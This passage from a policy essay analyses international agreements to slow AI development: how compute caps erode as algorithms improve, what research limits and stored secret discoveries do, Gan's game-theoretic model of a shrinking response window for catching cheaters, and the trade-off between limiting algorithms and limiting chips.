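That calculation appears in a newsletter by a co-author of both the 2024 and 2025 studies. His best guess is that the computing requirement for all training, including post-training, falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he admits his guess might vary from day to day. This implies a wait of 2.7 years, with a range of 1.6 to 9. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a lower range of 2 to 6, which implies a wait of 3.5 to 9 years. A government that set a cap of 10^24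 today couldn't safely assume that the cap would work for more than two or three years without other limits.

### How much time a research limit adds

A research limit would make a cap last longer by slowing the fall in computing requirements. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would leave only 1% to 10% of the earlier research effort. If progress slowed in proportion, requirements would take 10 to 100 times as long to fall by the same amount. If progress instead depended on the square root of effort, it would continue at 10% to about 32% of the earlier pace, and the same fall would take about 3 to 10 times as long.

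The table shows how many years a 5 × 10^26 capability would take to fit under a cap of 10^24.

| r before the limit | No research limit | Pace falls to 32% | Pace falls to 10% | Pace falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 18 | 57 | 570 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 11 | 35 | 350 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 22 | 220 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 15 | 150 |

Even an imperfect research limit could add more time than a stricter cap. Making the cap ten times as strict adds 2.1 years at r = 3 and about seven months at r = 60. Slowing research to 32% of its normal pace adds about 12 years at r = 3 and more than three years at r = 60. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research limit if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

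The longest waits are rough estimates. Scher calls his guess speculative and notes that it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the law. Criminal penalties would also do little to discourage researchers whose government had ordered the work. And if AI made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, a tenth of the researchers could do as much as all of them did before.

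The calculation also assumes that everyone benefits from the same progress. If a project makes a discovery in secret, the computing requirement falls only for that project, and other governments would keep planning for the old requirement.

### Stored discoveries

A secret project could collect better methods for years without using them, while all the country's large data centers did permitted work. It could then apply the methods together in those same data centers.

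Suppose a government has a declared site with 200,000 H100s that serve customers. With today's methods, a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take that site about 72 days. Inspectors who noticed the switch to training on the first day would have ten weeks to get the power cut or start a run of their own. If researchers working in secret had made training ten times as efficient, the run would take about a week, and if they had made it a hundred times as efficient, 17 hours. The chips would have complied with the agreement until the day of the switch, so a perfect record of their use would have given no warning.

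A project might accumulate efficiency gains slowly. Working at a tenth of the world's earlier pace, it would need ten years to make one ordinary year of progress, which multiplies training efficiency by 3 on the lowest estimate and 60 on the highest. With enough automated researchers, it might work much faster. At the full earlier pace and r = 10, it could make training a hundred times as efficient in two years.

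Stored methods are also risky if the project has tested them only on small models, and several new ones might interfere with each other in a large run. Inspectors reviewing the training code might find the methods before the run. A government ready to abandon the agreement could expel the inspectors beforehand, but that would warn the other parties.

Even if inspectors found the store early, they would have trouble getting rid of it. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each is. He considers losing track of chips difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Each government might also keep its own store in case the other had one, and neither could prove that it had none.

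### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

Warning time can shrink even if nobody discovers anything, because the number of compliant chips may keep growing. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies this problem in a model of two rival countries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the country that is behind, the follower, two sources of progress:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × capability gap

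The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Gan sets δ at about 10.6%, so diffusion closes roughly a tenth of the remaining gap each month. It accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first but contributes less as the gap narrows. A follower that is six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

Both countries then agree to pause for 36 months. They stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. The later in the pause the follower secretly resumes its research, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up. Gan's response window is the time the follower takes to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart. If the leader can restart immediately, the window falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.74 after two, although the gap between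 the countries hasn't changed. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a violation would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later.

Gan then asks how long both countries would find the agreement worth keeping. He assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without a response, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Monitoring produces m findings a month on average when someone cheats. If the window is w months, the chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

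m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

More monitoring can therefore make up for a shorter window, but it lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Each gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056, and the window has to be at least 6.89 months.

On these assumptions, the countries can sustain cooperation until month 18.9, when the window falls below that length. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain it until month 31.8. By then, too little of the pause remains for a secret program to catch up before the leader restarts. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement isn't worth starting.

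Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, which determine the payoffs, so these dates aren't forecasts. He also finds that compute growth and the cost of monitoring affect the result most. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If compute stopped growing, the window would stop shrinking. If AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to advance from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, the end of cooperation moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

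Rivals with similar amounts of compute have less time to respond. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, that pair could never reach an agreement.

In this model, monitoring just strong enough to remove the incentive to cheat gives inspectors a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. A government that feared a single successful violation would want a much higher chance.

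Two assumptions make the window look shorter than it might be. First, Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final capability level first. Second, he assumes the secret program can use as much compute as the follower's normal research program would, and that this amount grows with the country's total. If auditors watched most of the chips, a secret program could use only the chips they weren't watching.

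### Limiting algorithms or limiting compute

Plan A restricts algorithmic progress but lets compute grow, because algorithms can spread to secret projects while chips stay where auditors can guard them.

Suppose a secret project has 1/200 of the computing power that declared projects use for research. The declared projects want AI as capable as they could build today with 100 times as much compute. If they achieve this with better algorithms and publish them, the secret project's chips also become up to 100 times as useful. If they instead use 100 times as many chips, the secret project gains nothing, and its computing power falls to 1/20,000 of theirs.

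One of the plan's authors has extended the 67% estimate for leaked algorithms to AI progress as a whole. If half of that progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, he expects that secret projects could use about 38% of it under full research transparency. If all progress came from compute, his other assumptions would put the figure at only 10%, since a few model weights might still leak.

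Extra compute would also let governments choose safer methods. For example, they could ban a training method that made a model's reasoning unreadable, then use more chips to make up for the lost efficiency. Under a tight limit on compute, the same ban would force them to accept a less capable model.

The opposite choice is to restrict compute more and algorithms less. Its main advantage is that inspectors can count chips, and one of Plan A's authors acknowledges that such a version would be easier to enforce. Keeping the stock of chips smaller would also make secret training runs easier to rule out. A frontier run needs 160,000 H100s. That is about 0.8% of the chips that Epoch AI counts today, if each is worth one H100, but 0.08% of the 200 million in Plan A's scenario at the start of 2029. With that larger stock, inspectors would have to account for chips ten times as precisely to offer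 the same assurance.

More chips also make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. One of the plan's authors estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years. Both countries could then race using all the chips they had built in the meantime. Plan A proposes building new American data centers in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where neither country could easily defend them against the other. If the agreement failed, each would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. This might also slow the shrinking of Gan's window, since a country that broke out would lose most of its newest chips. But it would require both governments to put some of their most valuable equipment beside a rival and trust that the plan to destroy it would work.

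Restricting only compute also has a serious weakness, because at r = 6 every hidden chip would become six times as useful each year. Barnett's plan, like the MIRI draft it follows, therefore restricts both compute and algorithmic research. This gives secret projects fewer algorithms to copy and limits the number of chips a government could use for training if it broke the agreement. It also gives up most of the benefits and safety research that Plan A is meant to get from more capable AI.

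Plan A carries a larger risk if its research limit fails, because the speedups from stored discoveries and additional chips multiply. A country with ten times as many chips and methods ten times as efficient could do a given training run up to 100 times as fast. With a fixed number of chips, the same discoveries would make the run only ten times as fast.
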